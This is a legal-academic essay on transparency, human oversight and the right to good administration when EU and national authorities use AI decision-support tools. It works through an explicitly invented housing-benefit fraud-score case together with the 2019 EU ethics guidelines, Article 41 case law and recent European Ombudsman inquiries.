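# Transparency and human oversight of AI: from ethics guidelines to legal rights in public administration

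## What AI ethics guidelines mean by transparency and human oversight

Transparency and human oversight recur as demands in ethical principles for artificial intelligence. Roughly, transparency means that people can find out when and how an AI system has affected them, and human oversight means that people can check the system, overrule it or switch it off. Both matter a great deal in public administration, where authorities use AI to look for benefit fraud, choose tax returns for audit and sort visa applications, and the people affected can't choose a different authority. Administrative law already requires authorities to act fairly, give reasons and answer to a court. These legal requirements overlap with the ethical ones, but the two differ in what an affected person can do with them.

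### An invented case: the suspended housing benefit

In an invented example, a tenant in a city in the EU earns a low wage and receives housing benefit. The city's benefits office uses software bought from a private company to give every open file a monthly fraud-risk score between 0 and 100. The software flags any file that scores above 80. In March the tenant's score jumps from 22 to 87 because her brother registered at her address for six weeks while he looked for a flat, and an undeclared second adult in the household raises the score steeply. The official who handles her file sees the score and the flag but not the cause. He suspends the payments the same morning and sends a standard letter that mentions "irregularities" but not the software. Without the payments, she is behind with the rent by May.

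The official, who had the legal power to suspend payments, formally made this decision using a number the software produced. This is decision support, in which an official formally decides with an AI output, such as a score or a draft, available to him. If the software had stopped the payments by itself, the decision would have been solely automated, meaning that it had no meaningful human involvement.

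The tenant would hardly notice the difference, since the money stops either way. It matters a great deal in law, because Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) specifically protects people against solely automated decisions. The line is hard to draw because it is unclear what counts as "meaningful" human involvement. An official who approves two hundred flags a day, spending a few seconds on each, has the power to decide but barely uses it.

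### The kinds of rule

What the tenant can do about the suspension also depends on the kind of rule she invokes.

| Kind of rule | Who makes it | Example | Its use to the tenant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter right | The EU and its member states, in the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which ranks with the EU treaties | The right to good administration (Article 41) | A court can set aside conflicting rules, if the Charter applies to the authority at all |
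| General principle of EU law | The EU's Court of Justice, drawing on legal traditions that member states share | The right to a hearing before an adverse decision | She can rely on it when a national authority acts within the scope of EU law |
| EU regulation | The EU legislature | The GDPR; the AI Act | It applies directly in every member state, and she can rely on any provision that gives individuals a right |
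| National statute | The national parliament | An administrative procedure act | She can object or appeal under it before national authorities and courts |
| Non-binding guideline | Expert groups and international organisations | The 2019 guidelines on trustworthy AI | No court will enforce it, though she can cite it in a complaint |

A Charter right outranks a city's benefit rules, but the Charter binds member states only when they implement EU law, and housing benefit is largely governed by national law. So an ordinary statute on administrative procedure may help this tenant more than a fundamental right would.

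### The 2019 guidelines

In June 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive, set up a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence. Its 52 members came from universities, companies, trade unions, consumer organisations and other civil-society groups. They wrote the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), published on 8 April after a consultation on a draft drew more than 500 comments. The guidelines are not binding, and are meant for anyone who develops, deploys or uses AI in a professional role. That includes benefits offices, since the experts noted in the draft that governments run AI systems as well as regulate them.

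The group defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. It derived four ethical principles from fundamental rights: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability. Explicability means that a system's workings and purpose are open and its decisions are explainable as far as possible. The group then derived seven requirements from these principles. The first is human agency and oversight, and the fourth is transparency. The other five cover technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, fairness and inclusion, social and environmental benefit, and accountability.

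A final chapter turns each requirement into questions that an organisation can ask itself. In *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Nathalie Smuha (2019), a lawyer who coordinated the group for the Commission, writes that the group did this because many bodies had already published lists of principles, and the experts wanted to avoid adding another that organisations could sign for publicity and then ignore.

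**Transparency** has three parts in the guidelines. Traceability means that an organisation documents the data and processes behind a system's outputs, so that someone can later reconstruct how a particular output came about. Explainability means being able to explain the technical process and the human decisions around it in terms that suit the listener. Communication means telling people that they are dealing with an AI system and what it can and can't do, including how accurate it is.

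In the tenant's case, a log showing that the March score drew on the address register would provide traceability. Telling her that the second registered adult had pushed the score up would be an explanation. A line in the letter saying that the office uses a risk score, and how often the score is wrong, would be communication. An office can do one of these without the others. This office could, for example, keep excellent logs without disclosing what is in them.

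The experts concede that sometimes nobody can explain why a model produced a given output or which combination of inputs led to it. For these "black boxes" they propose other measures, such as traceability, auditing and openness about the system's abilities, provided that the system as a whole respects fundamental rights. How much explanation a system needs depends on the context and on how much harm an error would do. Losing the rent money is a serious harm, so the office should explain a great deal, but the experts give no way to measure how much is enough.

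The final guidelines combine **human agency and human oversight** in one requirement. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), which had five principles and ten requirements, listed "Respect for Human Autonomy" separately from "Governance of AI Autonomy (Human oversight)". The two still concern different people. Agency means that those who use a system or live with its results should know enough to make informed choices and, where possible, to challenge the system. Under agency, the group also mentions the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision. Oversight is the job of those who run or supervise the system. The city could have plenty of oversight, with a department head who studies the error rates every month and can switch the software off, while the tenant, who has never heard of the score, has no agency.

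The group describes three approaches to oversight, and its wording matters because later texts repeat it:

- **Human-in-the-loop** is the "capability for human intervention in every decision cycle": a person can step in each time the system produces a result.
- **Human-on-the-loop** is the capability to step in at the design stage and to keep watch over the system once it is running.
- **Human-in-command** is the capability to oversee the system's overall activity, including its wider economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and to decide when and how to use it. That can mean deciding not to use it in a particular situation, fixing how much discretion people keep, or making sure that someone can override it.

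The official who opens each flagged file is in the loop. A team that set the threshold at 80 and tracks how many flags are wrong is on the loop. The city's leadership is in command if it can cancel the contract or forbid officials to suspend payments based on a score alone.

All three definitions require only that people be able to exercise oversight. An official who could look behind the score but never does still counts as a human in the loop, so the definition is easier to satisfy than it sounds. The guidelines also do not ask for a human in every loop, so "human oversight" is not a promise that a person will decide each case. The experts write that intervention in every decision cycle is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". Software that scores tens of thousands of files a month, for example, would save no work if someone had to redo each score by hand. Under the guidelines,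 the less people can oversee a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs.

### How the guidelines relate to law

The group defines trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, but its advice covers only the ethical and robust components and assumes that organisations already obey the law. A benefits office that works through all seven requirements therefore still doesn't know whether it may legally suspend the payments.

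This separation was made only after the 2018 draft, which had two components, "ethical purpose" and technical robustness. Ethical purpose covered fundamental rights, applicable regulation and moral principles. Many commenters objected that this mixed law and ethics. According to Smuha, they thought it confusing at best, and at worst an invitation to "ethics-washing", the use of voluntary principles to stave off binding rules. The group set up a small legal task force to review the text. It split the first component into "lawful" and "ethical", and stressed that many of the ethical principles already exist as legal obligations that no one can opt out of.

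The guidelines still use law as a source of values. The group ties respect for autonomy to Articles 1 and 6 of the Charter, on human dignity and on liberty and security, and explicability to Article 47, on the right to an effective remedy and a fair trial. The tie to Article 47 shows that the experts think an explanation should help people contest a decision, which they can't properly do without knowing its grounds. This suggests that the tenant needs to hear about the address register, rather than how machine learning works, so that she can reply that her brother has moved out.

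Good administration gets much less attention. The right appears once, in a list of citizens' rights that also includes voting, access to public documents and petitions, and none of the guidelines' requirements builds on it. This is surprising at first, because Article 41 contains the duty to give reasons, the closest thing in the Charter to a right to an explanation of an official decision. The experts probably did not develop the right to good administration because they wrote for everyone who builds or runs AI, and private companies have no such duty. But a public authority that uses the guidelines to identify its legal duties will miss the part of the law that concerns it most.

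### From the guidelines to later texts

The High-Level Expert Group on AI tested its questions on organisations in the second half of 2019. More than 350 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* (2020), and the group also held fifty in-depth interviews with companies. It published the revised questions on 17 July 2020. *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020) expressly covers decision support and includes risk prediction and predictive policing among its examples.

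Several of the questions closely fit the benefits office. Do the people concerned know that a decision or piece of advice came from an algorithm? Has the organisation taken steps to keep its staff from relying too much on the system? (Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence points against it.) Have the overseers had specific training? Is there a "stop button" or another safe way to abort an operation? Can the organisation trace which data and which model or rules led to a recommendation, and has it told users the error rate? On these facts, the office does not meet the awareness requirement, because its letter leaves out the score. It would also struggle with the question about over-reliance, because its official suspends payments based on a score whose basis he can't check.

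The list is weaker on explanation. It distinguishes "end-users", here the official, from "subjects", the people whom the system affects, here the tenant. The introduction to the part on explainability says that people directly and indirectly affected by decisions should be able to understand and contest them. But the only two questions that follow are whether the organisation has explained the system's decisions to users and whether it keeps checking that users understand them. On a natural reading, the office could answer yes to both after a good staff training day, even if it had explained nothing to the tenant.

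The experts also advise organisations to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they start on the list. Their sample questions cover discrimination, children, data protection, and freedom of expression and assembly, but not good administration or access to a court. Organisations assess their own systems, and the experts tell them to choose and add questions as they see fit. The experts guarantee nothing about a system that passes.

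Governments also took up transparency and human oversight internationally. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), six weeks after the EU guidelines appeared. It revised the standard in 2023 and 2024. The current version lists human agency and oversight as an example of safeguards for human rights and democratic values. Under safety, the OECD has explicitly asked since 2024 for mechanisms to override, repair or retire a system that risks causing undue harm. The 2024 revision also placed traceability under accountability, whereas the EU guidelines treat it as part of transparency.

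The OECD's transparency principle calls for information about the data, factors or logic behind an output only "where feasible and useful". It does not apply that condition to information that lets people adversely affected by an output challenge it, although a general reference to context and the state of the art qualifies the whole principle. If the benefits office could not explain the score, it would still be expected to give the tenant enough information to contest it. An OECD recommendation is a political commitment, however, and the governments that adhere to it undertake only to do their best.

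The recommendation from UNESCO (2021), the United Nations organisation for education, science and culture, came closer to administrative law, and most of what it asks for would be familiar to an administrative lawyer. The member states adopted it on 23 November 2021, and it addresses states both as lawmakers and as users of AI. It covers decision support, since people should know when a decision "is informed by" an algorithm as well as when an algorithm makes it. They should also be able to ask a public institution for an explanation, learn the reasons for a decision that affects their rights, and put their side to a designated member of staff who can review and correct it. In the tenant's case, this would mean a letter that mentions the score and names someone who can reverse the suspension.

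UNESCO's idea of oversight is also wider, covering public oversight of AI as well as supervision by individuals. It says that ethical and legal responsibility must always be traceable to a person or an existing legal entity, so a city could not answer the tenant's complaint by blaming the software. But UNESCO asks its member states to apply all this "on a voluntary basis", through whatever laws or other measures they think necessary, so the tenant cannot sue under the text even though it is the most useful one to her.

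Recital 27 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 general law on artificial intelligence, refers to the expert group's 2019 guidelines and summarises their seven requirements, which it calls non-binding "principles". Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before the articles of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but a recital creates no duty by itself. Recital 27 recommends the principles as a basis for codes of conduct, while the Act's obligations are set out in its articles.

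The summary also changes the content a little. It keeps the three parts of transparency and adds a fourth, informing affected persons about their rights. The recital describes AI as a tool that serves people, respects their dignity and autonomy, and remains under appropriate human control, but it omits the idea that a person should be able to challenge the system. This narrows agency and leaves mostly oversight, which the authority exercises.

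### Does voluntary ethics delay binding law?

Thomas Metzinger, a professor of philosophy at the University of Mainz and one of the experts who wrote the guidelines, sharply criticized them when they were released, in an article that spoke of "ethical white-washing". He argued that companies cultivate ethical debates "to buy time", distracting the public while they put off regulation. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom (2019), who had worked with Metzinger on passages left out of the final text, shared his disappointment.

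The critics pointed to the expert group's membership and to how the text was edited. *No red lines*, by AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that investigates automated decision-making, counts 23 company representatives among the 52 experts, not including lobby associations. It also says that the terms "red lines" and "non-negotiable" were replaced, at the urging of industry members, by softer talk of "concerns" and "tensions". Metzinger concluded that the document no longer contained any non-negotiable principle. In Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation*, he called the guidelines industry-dominated and short of normative substance, but also the "best thing we have on the planet right now".

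Smuha replies that the critics are addressing the wrong body, since the Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines and an expert group has no power to make law. In her view, ethics and law have different functions and neither can replace the other. Plenty of EU legislation already applied to AI, and no one had halted further legislation. She also says that the group adopted the text by consensus and that any member could have added a dissenting opinion, but none did. That weakens the idea that an industry bloc outvoted the rest, although a consensus rule also lets any bloc hold out for softer language.

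The final text supports Metzinger's account of the red lines less than he suggests. It drops the term "red lines", but the experts state that certain rights, including human dignity, are absolute and not open to balancing. They also write that a system "should not proceed in that form" where no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, which amounts to a red line. However, the text does not list the systems that cross it, so each organisation judges its own case.

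Smuha's best evidence is the set of policy recommendations that the same experts sent the Commission in June 2019. They asked it to consider mandatory traceability, auditability and advance oversight for AI systems that can significantly affect people's lives. They also raised a right to information about government decisions informed by AI. Experts who wanted ethics to replace law would probably not have written this. The guidelines did not prevent a binding law, since the EU later passed the AI Act. It is harder to say whether they delayed it, because nobody knows how fast the Commission would have moved without them. Five years passed between the guidelines and the Act, and a tenant who lost her benefit in that time had to rely on the GDPR, national procedure law and, if it applied to her city, the Charter.

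## The right to good administration and whom it binds

Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone a right to good administration, which broadly means that an authority must treat people fairly when making decisions about them. EU judges had developed most of its content in earlier cases, many of them disputes between companies and the European Commission. The right concerns how an authority reaches its decision, so it applies whatever tools the authority uses, including AI. However, the article binds only the EU's own bodies, so the tenant who lost her housing benefit because of a fraud score can't rely on it against a city benefits office, though it would help her if it applied.

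### What Article 41 contains

The first paragraph entitles every person to have their affairs handled "impartially, fairly and within a reasonable time". Craig's (2021) commentary on the provision, *Article 41*, treats this as a right in itself. The second paragraph lists a few more specific rights that it "includes", so a person can still rely on the first paragraph for anything else that fairness requires.

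The Court of Justice takes impartiality to require that officials not be biased against the person and that the authority offer enough guarantees to rule out any legitimate doubt about bias. An authority can therefore fail the test even if its officials are unprejudiced. Suppose the city's software gave high scores to people who live with relatives, and this mostly affected immigrant families. The tenant could ask what the office had done to rule out bias, without having to show that anyone disliked her. This extends the Court's test slightly, from people to software.

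AI may make the reasonable-time requirement easier to meet. *Evolving AI-based Automation* (Galetta and Hofmann, 2023) notes that software can search and organise files much faster than officials can.

**The right to be heard** means that an authority must tell a person the case against her and let her respond before it takes an individual decision that harms her. A chance to reply in writing is often enough, and she has no general right to cross-examine anyone. The right applies even if the relevant legislation doesn't mention it. In *Lisrestal*, the Commission demanded repayment of European Social Fund money that a Portuguese firm had received, after letting the national ministry comment but not the firm. The EU's courts held that the firm should also have had a chance to respond.

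However, nobody has a right to a hearing on general rules unless legislation grants one. The Court made this clear in *Atlanta*, in which a company sought compensation for harm caused by a regulation on the banana market. By the same logic, the tenant could demand a hearing before the office suspended her payments, but not when it decided that the software should flag every score above 80.

**Access to the file** lets a person see the evidence and respond to it. Judges developed this right in competition law, where the Commission's files can be very large. In *Aalborg Portland* (2004), the Commission had accused cement producers of anti-competitive agreements. It had given each company a selection of documents but refused access to the whole investigation file. The Court held that a company must be able to examine every document in the investigation that may be relevant to its defence, whether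 the document helps or incriminates it.

An authority can withhold business secrets, other confidential information and its internal documents. But it can't refuse all access by citing confidentiality in general terms, or hand over blank pages without a readable version or a summary. People have no general right to see the documents in other people's cases.

If an authority wrongly withholds a document it used as evidence, the person affected must show that the decision would have been different without it. If the document would have helped her, she only has to show that it could have been useful to her defence. Craig explains that the authority can't repair the breach by producing the document once the case reaches court, because by then she has lost the chance to use it before the authority decided.

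The second paragraph of Article 41 also requires the administration to give reasons for its decisions. The fourth lets people write to EU institutions in any of the treaty languages and get an answer in the same language.

The third paragraph provides for compensation, but this is rarely easy to obtain. The EU pays only for sufficiently serious breaches, where an authority has "manifestly and gravely disregarded the limits on its discretion" (Fink and Gentile, 2023, *Article 41*). The Court has also considered reasonable reliance on another authority's assessment when judging how serious a mistake was. If it extended this to reliance on software, an office could defend a bad decision by arguing that it had trusted a reputable system, and fewer people would get compensation.

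### The duty to examine a case carefully

An authority must also examine all the relevant aspects of a case carefully and impartially, a duty that is important for AI but is not mentioned in the text of Article 41. Lawyers often call this the duty of care, and Craig regards it as part of fairness under the first paragraph. The European Court of Justice's *Technische Universität München v Hauptzollamt München-Mitte* (1991), a case about an electron microscope, illustrates the duty well.

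The Technical University of Munich had imported the microscope from Japan. Scientific instruments were free of customs duty unless a manufacturer in the European Community made an equivalent one. German customs first let the microscope in free and then demanded 31,110 marks in duty. When the university objected, the Commission had to decide whether an equivalent existed. Following the procedure, it consulted a group of experts and concluded that a Philips model was equivalent.

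The Commission admitted that it always followed these experts, because it had no other information about the instruments. The Court held that experts relied on in this way had to know the relevant scientific fields or take advice from people who did, though it did not hold that the reliance was unlawful in itself. Nothing showed that the experts met either condition, so the Commission had failed to examine the case carefully. It had also given the university no chance to comment on the experts' information, although the university knew best what it needed the microscope for. The Commission's reasons merely repeated the wording of an earlier decision. The Court declared the Commission's decision invalid.

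The tenant's case looks similar, with a fraud score in place of the experts. Her official follows the score because he has no other basis for a decision. Applied to her case, the judgment suggests that an office may rely on software in this way only if the software is competent to answer the question. A score that shows how closely a household resembles past fraud cases doesn't establish that this household has broken the rules. The judgment does not settle whether a human must do the examining.

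The European Court of Justice also explained that procedure matters so much in technical cases because judges leave an authority some freedom to make complex assessments. They must therefore be able to check that it gathered the right facts and listened to the person concerned. This reasoning fits AI well, since a judge is even less able to redo a machine-learning model's calculations than to compare two microscopes.

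The extent of the duty is unclear. In *Sytraval*, a dispute about state aid, the lower EU court held that the Commission had to examine objections that a complainant would certainly have raised if it had seen the relevant information. On appeal, the Court of Justice was more cautious, holding that the Commission did not have to debate the matter with the complainant but might have to look beyond the facts the complainant had raised.

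### Which authorities have to comply

Unlike most Charter rights, Article 41 does not bind member states even when they implement EU law, because its first paragraph refers only to the "institutions, bodies, offices and agencies of the Union". In *MM*, an older asylum case, the Court seemed to apply the article to a member state, but it has usually read the wording literally.

The Court has filled most of this gap by treating good administration as a general principle of EU law as well as a Charter right. National authorities must therefore respect the principle whenever they act within the scope of EU law. Fink and Gentile cite *R.N.N.S. and K.A.*, a case against the Dutch foreign minister, in which the Court confirmed that Article 41 does not bind member states but the general principle does.

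EMR's *Overview CJEU and ECtHR case law* (2026) reports that the Court applied the principle in a case about the Hungarian radio station Klubrádió. EU law gave the Hungarian authorities six weeks to decide on the use of a radio frequency, and they took far longer. The Court ruled that Hungary had breached both the deadline and the principle of good administration.

National authorities can't avoid the principle by pleading a heavy workload either. In *Kamino* (2014), the Dutch government argued that hearing everyone first would be inefficient because customs officials sent out so many demands for payment. The Court held that the right to a hearing still applied, but that a court should annul a demand only if a hearing could have changed the outcome. If EU law governed the tenant's case, she would probably pass this test, because she could have explained that her brother was staying for only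 a few weeks.

Her protection therefore depends on who decides and under which rules:

| Situation | What the person can rely on |
|---|---|
| An EU body decides. For example, the Commission stops an allowance that it pays to one of its own staff. | Article 41 itself |
| A national authority applies EU law. For example, the city refuses housing benefit to a worker from another member state who claims equal treatment under EU free-movement rules. | The general principle of good administration, including the hearing, access to the file, careful examination and reasons |
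| A national authority applies only national law. This is the tenant's case. | National procedure law and the national constitution, plus the GDPR for her personal data |
| A private company supplies the software. | No right to good administration against the company, so she has to complain about the office |

The tenant might argue that the GDPR brings her whole case within EU law, because the software processes her personal data. That argument holds for the processing itself. It is much less certain that the GDPR makes the suspension of a purely national benefit an application of EU law, so she would be unwise to rely on this argument alone.

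National law may protect her at least as well. Many countries have general rules on hearings and access to files, and some go further than Article 41. In France, authorities that use an algorithm to reach an individual decision must tell the person concerned, who can ask for details of how it worked.

Fink and Gentile raise the possibility of extending the right, or at least the values behind it, to private companies that work closely with public authorities. For now, when an authority buys software from a company, the right binds only the authority.

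### What a person may see when an authority uses AI

In the tenant's case, the rights to a hearing and to file access could cover three kinds of information: the entry in the address register (the input), the score of 87 (the output), and how the model got from one to the other. The case for showing her the input and output is fairly strong, but her right to see the model's workings is doubtful.

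*Citizens’ Right to Information and the Principle of Good Administration* (Høgenhaug and Motzfeldt, 2024) reaches roughly this conclusion after a close reading of the case law. It examines AI that helps establish the facts of a case, rather than AI that interprets the law. Its examples range from a Danish system that uses ships' movements to identify those dredging sand to systems that estimate how likely a person is to stay unemployed. Fraud scores are also in this category, since officials use them as a preliminary assessment of the evidence.

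Høgenhaug and Motzfeldt start from the Court's view that a hearing should protect the person and help to establish the facts as precisely as possible, by allowing the authority to correct errors. They argue that a hearing can do neither unless the person can see the facts that the authority relies on, and that it makes no legal difference whether an official or a machine produced those facts. They therefore think it "highly likely" that the Court would require authorities to disclose both input and output, unless other people's rights or a public interest prevented it.

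They are less sure about the workings of the model. The file-access rules have never given people a right to a description of how an authority gathers its facts, although authorities have sometimes had to cover this when explaining a decision. Creating such a right at the level of the treaties would also be a large and expensive step for the Court. But a person who knows nothing about a model will find it hard to challenge its reliability.

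The best support for wider access comes from *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a case about the automated screening of airline passengers. The Court held that the people concerned must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence behind a decision. Høgenhaug and Motzfeldt expect this ruling to influence how the Court reads Article 41, but the case mainly concerned other Charter rights, such as privacy and data protection.

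"Input" also needs a careful definition. On file access, Høgenhaug and Motzfeldt refer to the "types of personal data" that a system processes. If the office told the tenant only that it uses "address data", she still wouldn't know that her brother's registration had caused the problem. Galetta and Hofmann ask for the sources of the information and the specific data that the system took into account. Theirs is the better reading, because a person can correct a mistaken entry only if she knows what it is.

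*Aalborg Portland* might help the tenant a little more. Suppose the office holds a test report showing that the software often wrongly flags people with short-term guests. The report would help her defence, so she could argue that she should see it. The office would probably reply that the report is an internal document or contains the supplier's business secrets. If the office relied on business secrets, it might still have to provide a summary. But it is an open question whether such a report belongs to her file, since it concerns the system and not her. Fink and Gentile raise the same question about training data and source code, and suggest that the general principle of transparency might support access to them.

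When Høgenhaug and Motzfeldt wrote in 2024, the Court had not interpreted the right to good administration in a case about AI-based administrative decisions, and it doesn't appear to have done so since. The closest later judgment is probably *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* of February 2025. According to Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg GDPR judgments from EU courts in 2025*, the Court held that organisations making automated decisions must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied, so that people can understand which of their data was used and how. But the judgment is based on the GDPR and doesn't settle what Article 41 requires.

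### Whether individual rights are enough

Galetta and Hofmann think that existing principles can deal with AI, provided that courts and authorities apply them strictly. They would apply these principles at two levels. At the level of the system, any use of software that limits fundamental rights needs a basis in law, and program code is not law. Legislation would therefore have to set out in advance which factors the software may use and how it should balance competing interests. Galetta and Hofmann also want regular checks on the software's accuracy.

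For each decision, an authority would have to record which data the system used, where the data came from and how the system's output influenced the decision. Galetta and Hofmann think the duty of care already requires such records, since an authority has to show that it decided on complete and reliable information. They value these records more than access to the code, because a person may learn little about her own case from a general account of how a system works. For the same reason, they are unimpressed by early experience with the French rules.

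Galetta and Hofmann want authorities to show how the system weighed the data, but they accept that with deep learning this is in principle impossible. Good records would show the tenant that the software had used her brother's registration, but not necessarily how much it had added to her score. If courts insisted that authorities show how the data were weighed, some systems would be unusable for decisions of this kind.

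A more basic objection is that the right to good administration protects people one at a time, while a software error can affect thousands at once. A careless official can handle only so many files before someone successfully complains, but a badly chosen threshold can harm everyone above it within a day. Nobody has a right to be heard when the authority chooses that threshold, so each person affected has to recognise the error afterwards and complain. Most of the harm remains if few people do so, and the courts may not be able to cope if everyone does. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government used a faulty automated calculation to demand repayments from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients, and it took years to put this right.

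One proposal would add collective safeguards to the individual rights. An independent authority would have to license AI systems before public bodies could use them in decisions, and people could challenge any decision that relied on an unlicensed system. A public body that learned of a fault would have to stop using the system and compensate everyone affected, without waiting for claims. This would probably require changing the Charter with the agreement of all member states, so it is unlikely to happen soon. The authority would also need enough expert staff to check systems properly without long delays.

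The objection seems right about people who never complain. If the tenant wins her case, her neighbour with the same wrong flag gets nothing unless the office chooses to review the neighbour's case. The legal basis and regular checks that Galetta and Hofmann ask for would catch some of these errors earlier, but strict hearing and file-access rights would not. The two approaches are compatible, though, and a duty to correct errors for everyone would be much easier to carry out if authorities kept the records that Galetta and Hofmann ask for.

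### The European Ombudsman and the Commission's AI tools

The European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in the EU's institutions, can look into an AI system before it has harmed anyone. She can't issue binding orders, but institutions have to answer her questions. In March 2024 the Ombudsman at the time, Emily O'Reilly, opened an initiative on how the Commission decides on and uses AI. She asked about three tools:

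- One would summarise and search the hundreds of thousands of comments that the public sends in on the Commission's proposals, and gauge how people feel about them.
- Another, which the Commission planned to buy from an outside company, would help officials to analyse the large files in competition cases.
- A third, called CHAI, would help to handle the thousands of complaints a year about national authorities that break EU law, by finding relevant information and drafting replies.

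O'Reilly asked what the tools could do, how the Commission had decided on them and what risks they posed to good administration. She also asked whether the Commission consulted outsiders, and how it would explain the tools' results and keep people in control.

The Commission replied in writing in July 2024, and its staff met hers in September. It said all three tools were still in development or procurement and would support officials, not replace them. It accepted that a public consultation could be useful but said it was not obliged to hold one. Its main internal framework was a policy document that referred, among other things, to the 2019 guidelines. It had not yet worked out which of its systems counted as high-risk under the AI Act.

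In the *Closing Note on the Strategic Initiative on how the European Commission decides* (2024), European Ombudsman O'Reilly welcomed the Commission's openness about its plans. Her main conclusion was that the principles of good administration apply to every AI system that supports the Commission's decisions, whether or not the AI Act treats the system as high-risk. She noted that many of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems correspond to these principles. For example, the requirement that outputs be accurate matches the duty to decide on reliable evidence, and the requirement that people be able to interpret them matches the duty to give reasons.

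O'Reilly was not satisfied with the assurance that officials would stay in charge, because officials who are merely allowed to depart from a system's suggestion may not provide effective oversight. She thought the Commission should train and encourage them to question the results. She also acknowledged that officials can't repeat all of a system's work, so oversight may never be complete. Among other things, she suggested that the Commission consider a public register of its AI systems, a voluntary code of conduct and a notice to people who receive replies written with the help of AI. She closed the initiative with these suggestions, without finding that the Commission had done anything wrong.

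Her successor, Teresa Anjinho, opened a related inquiry on 4 February 2026. A Polish company had complained that its funding application was evaluated unfairly because outside experts used AI systems to assess it (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning AI use in evaluation of EU funding proposals*, 2026). Anjinho found no grounds to investigate that evaluation, because the funding agency had explained it clearly, and decided to examine the general rules instead. She asked the agency and the Commission, among other things, whether experts have to disclose that they used AI, and whether the agency checks this on its own initiative or only after complaints. In the microscope case the Court asked whether the experts knew enough, and an authority may now also need to check that they did the work themselves. The inquiry was still under way when The Brussels Times' *Complaints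 to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* appeared in spring 2026.

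## Giving reasons for a decision that an AI system helped to make

Even after examining a case carefully, an authority must tell the person the facts and the law behind its decision. This duty to give reasons is part of the right to good administration and also appears in Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, one of the EU's two main treaties. AI makes this duty harder to fulfil, because an official who follows a score without understanding it has no reasons of their own to give.

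### What reasons are for

Reasons help the person affected decide whether to challenge the decision. The tenant whose letter mentioned only "irregularities" can't tell whether the office has made a mistake or has caught her breaking a rule she didn't know about, so she can't judge whether an appeal is worthwhile. Courts need reasons too, because judges can't review a ground that nobody has stated. Fink and Gentile's *Article 41* explains that the Court of Justice held in *Elf Aquitaine*, a competition case, that reasons must be clear and unequivocal enough for both purposes. The reasons must also show that the authority considered what the person said at the hearing.

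Having to write reasons also makes officials think. An official who must name the rule and the fact that justify a suspension may notice that he has neither. This works only if he writes the reasons himself, before the letter goes out.

How much an authority must explain depends on the decision. *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025), a post on the Australian public law blog AUSPUBLAW, gives the example of a driver filmed going through a red light, who can hardly demand a full explanation of the fine. A fraud score needs more explanation because, unlike the film, it doesn't show an offence. In the EU, case law summarised by Láncos (2026) in *Digitalisation of Public Administration in Europe* requires the reasons to cover both the law and the facts, and to be specific and concrete enough for the person to understand the grounds of the decision.

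### The visa cases: R.N.N.S. and K.A.

In *R.N.N.S. and K.A.*, the Court of Justice considered visa refusals that gave very short reasons. The duty to give reasons bound the Dutch authorities as a general principle of EU law. R.N.N.S., an Egyptian, wanted to visit his parents-in-law in the Netherlands. K.A., a Syrian living in Saudi Arabia, wanted to visit her children in the Netherlands. The Dutch foreign minister refused both visas because another member state had objected, Hungary to his and Germany to hers.

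Each applicant received a standard form with eleven boxes, on which an official had ticked the sixth. According to the text beside it, one or more member states considered the applicant a threat to public policy, internal security, public health or international relations. The form didn't name the state or specify which threat applied. R.N.N.S. had already gone to court when he learned that Hungary had objected. He then contacted Hungarian diplomats in several countries, but they didn't explain the objection. K.A. guessed that Germany had objected to her application and asked the minister to find out why, without success.

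In *Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2020), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a ticked box did not give sufficient reasons for a decision. Under the right to an effective remedy in Article 47 of the Charter, people must be able to learn the reasons for a decision, either from the decision itself or by asking. Otherwise they can't defend their rights properly or decide whether there is any point in going to court. The Dutch authorities therefore had to use the form's "Remarks" section to give the name of the objecting state, the specific ground and, where appropriate, the essence of that state's reasons. They also had to tell the applicant which authority in that state to contact.

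The Court was more cautious about what Dutch judges could review. Judges must look at all the facts and law behind a refusal. But because authorities have broad discretion over visas, judges check only that the refusal has a sufficiently solid factual basis and contains no manifest error. They can check that Hungary's objection concerned the right person, but whether it was justified is a matter for the Hungarian courts.

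A fraud score resembles Hungary's objection in that an authority adopts a conclusion it didn't reach itself and can't fully explain. If the same reasoning applied to the tenant, the office would have to say that the suspension was based on a score and name the specific breach it suspected. But the Court could accept limited review in the Netherlands because R.N.N.S. could turn to another court. No other court reviews a software supplier's scores, so if the court hearing the tenant's appeal doesn't examine hers, nobody will. This is a good reason to review scores more fully than foreign objections.

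### What the duty leaves unclear

Fink and Finck (2022), in *Reasoned A(I)dministration*, concluded that the duty to give reasons is a useful starting point when EU bodies use AI to inform their decisions, but that it leaves several aspects unclear. They found that neither the data protection rules for EU institutions nor the AI Act, then still a draft, filled the gaps. Part of the difficulty is that duties to give reasons were designed around human decision-makers and protect people against their known flaws, as Melanie Fink pointed out in a talk at the University of Liège, reported in Leiden University's *Gateways for Humanity* (2023).

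Some cases are still easy. Fink and Gentile imagine a border officer who refuses someone entry because an AI system has labelled the person a security risk. If the system is too opaque for the officer to know why it applied the label, the only reason he can give is "because the AI system said so", which does not satisfy Article 41.

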